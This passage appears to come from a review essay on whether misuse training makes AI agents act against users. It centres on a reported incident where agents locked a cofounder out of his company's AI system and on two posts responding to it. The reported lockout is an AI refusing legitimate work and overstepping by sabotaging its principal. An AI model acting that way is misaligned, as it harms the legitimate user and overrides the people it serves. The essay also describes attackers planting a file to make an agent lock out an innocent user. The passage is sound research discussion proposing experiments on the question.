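A more serious charge is that training against misuse can make a model act against the people it works for. simeon_c (2026) makes it in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, written after a group of AI agents locked the author's cofounder out of their company's AI system, reportedly for more than 24 hours. simeon_c argues that these models resist persistent manipulation better than any person does, and that training them to resist so strongly also makes them "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject.

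The agents' suspicion may be an adaptation to training full of attackers that is mismatched to a company where the user is the legitimate owner, but a single incident can't establish this. The agents might have misread their instructions or the state of the system, and nobody has shown that a version with less misuse training would have behaved differently. simeon_c proposes testing the idea with a series of tasks that come gradually closer to computer security, and predicts that agents will act against users more often as the tasks get closer. The post also suggests comparing models that have safeguards trained into them with models that have only external filters.

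simeon_c's tentative recommendation is to remove most safeguards on computer security, including filters, and to keep the classifiers for biological weapons while dropping the corresponding training of the model itself. For biological weapons, this would mean relying on a guard instead of on the model's own dispositions. Anthropic's results make that more plausible than it would have been a few years ago, but they come from guarding models that also had refusal training. They don't show how well a guard would work alone. simeon_c also suspects that filters might cause some of the same trouble, because a filter that triggers can end an agent's run.

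hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, responds to the same incident by separating what a model refuses from how it refuses. An agent that won't do a task should stop and tell the user. The provider can decide whether to suspend an account, but the agent shouldn't lock people out or sabotage their work. hadad adds that attackers could exploit an agent that does. By planting a file that makes an innocent user look guilty, they could get the agent to shut that user out. And because developers train models to hold firm when people argue with a refusal, the user might find it hard to get the decision reversed.

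This is a good reason to keep misuse training despite one lockout. A developer can reward an agent for declining a task and penalise it for acting against the user, and nothing in the incident shows that a developer can't do both. But hadad offers no experiment either, and if training against manipulation does produce a general hostility to users, penalising lockouts might only suppress its most visible form. Researchers could check this by training two copies of an agent to refuse the same requests, penalising only one for acting against users, and then testing both on kinds of sabotage the training never covered.
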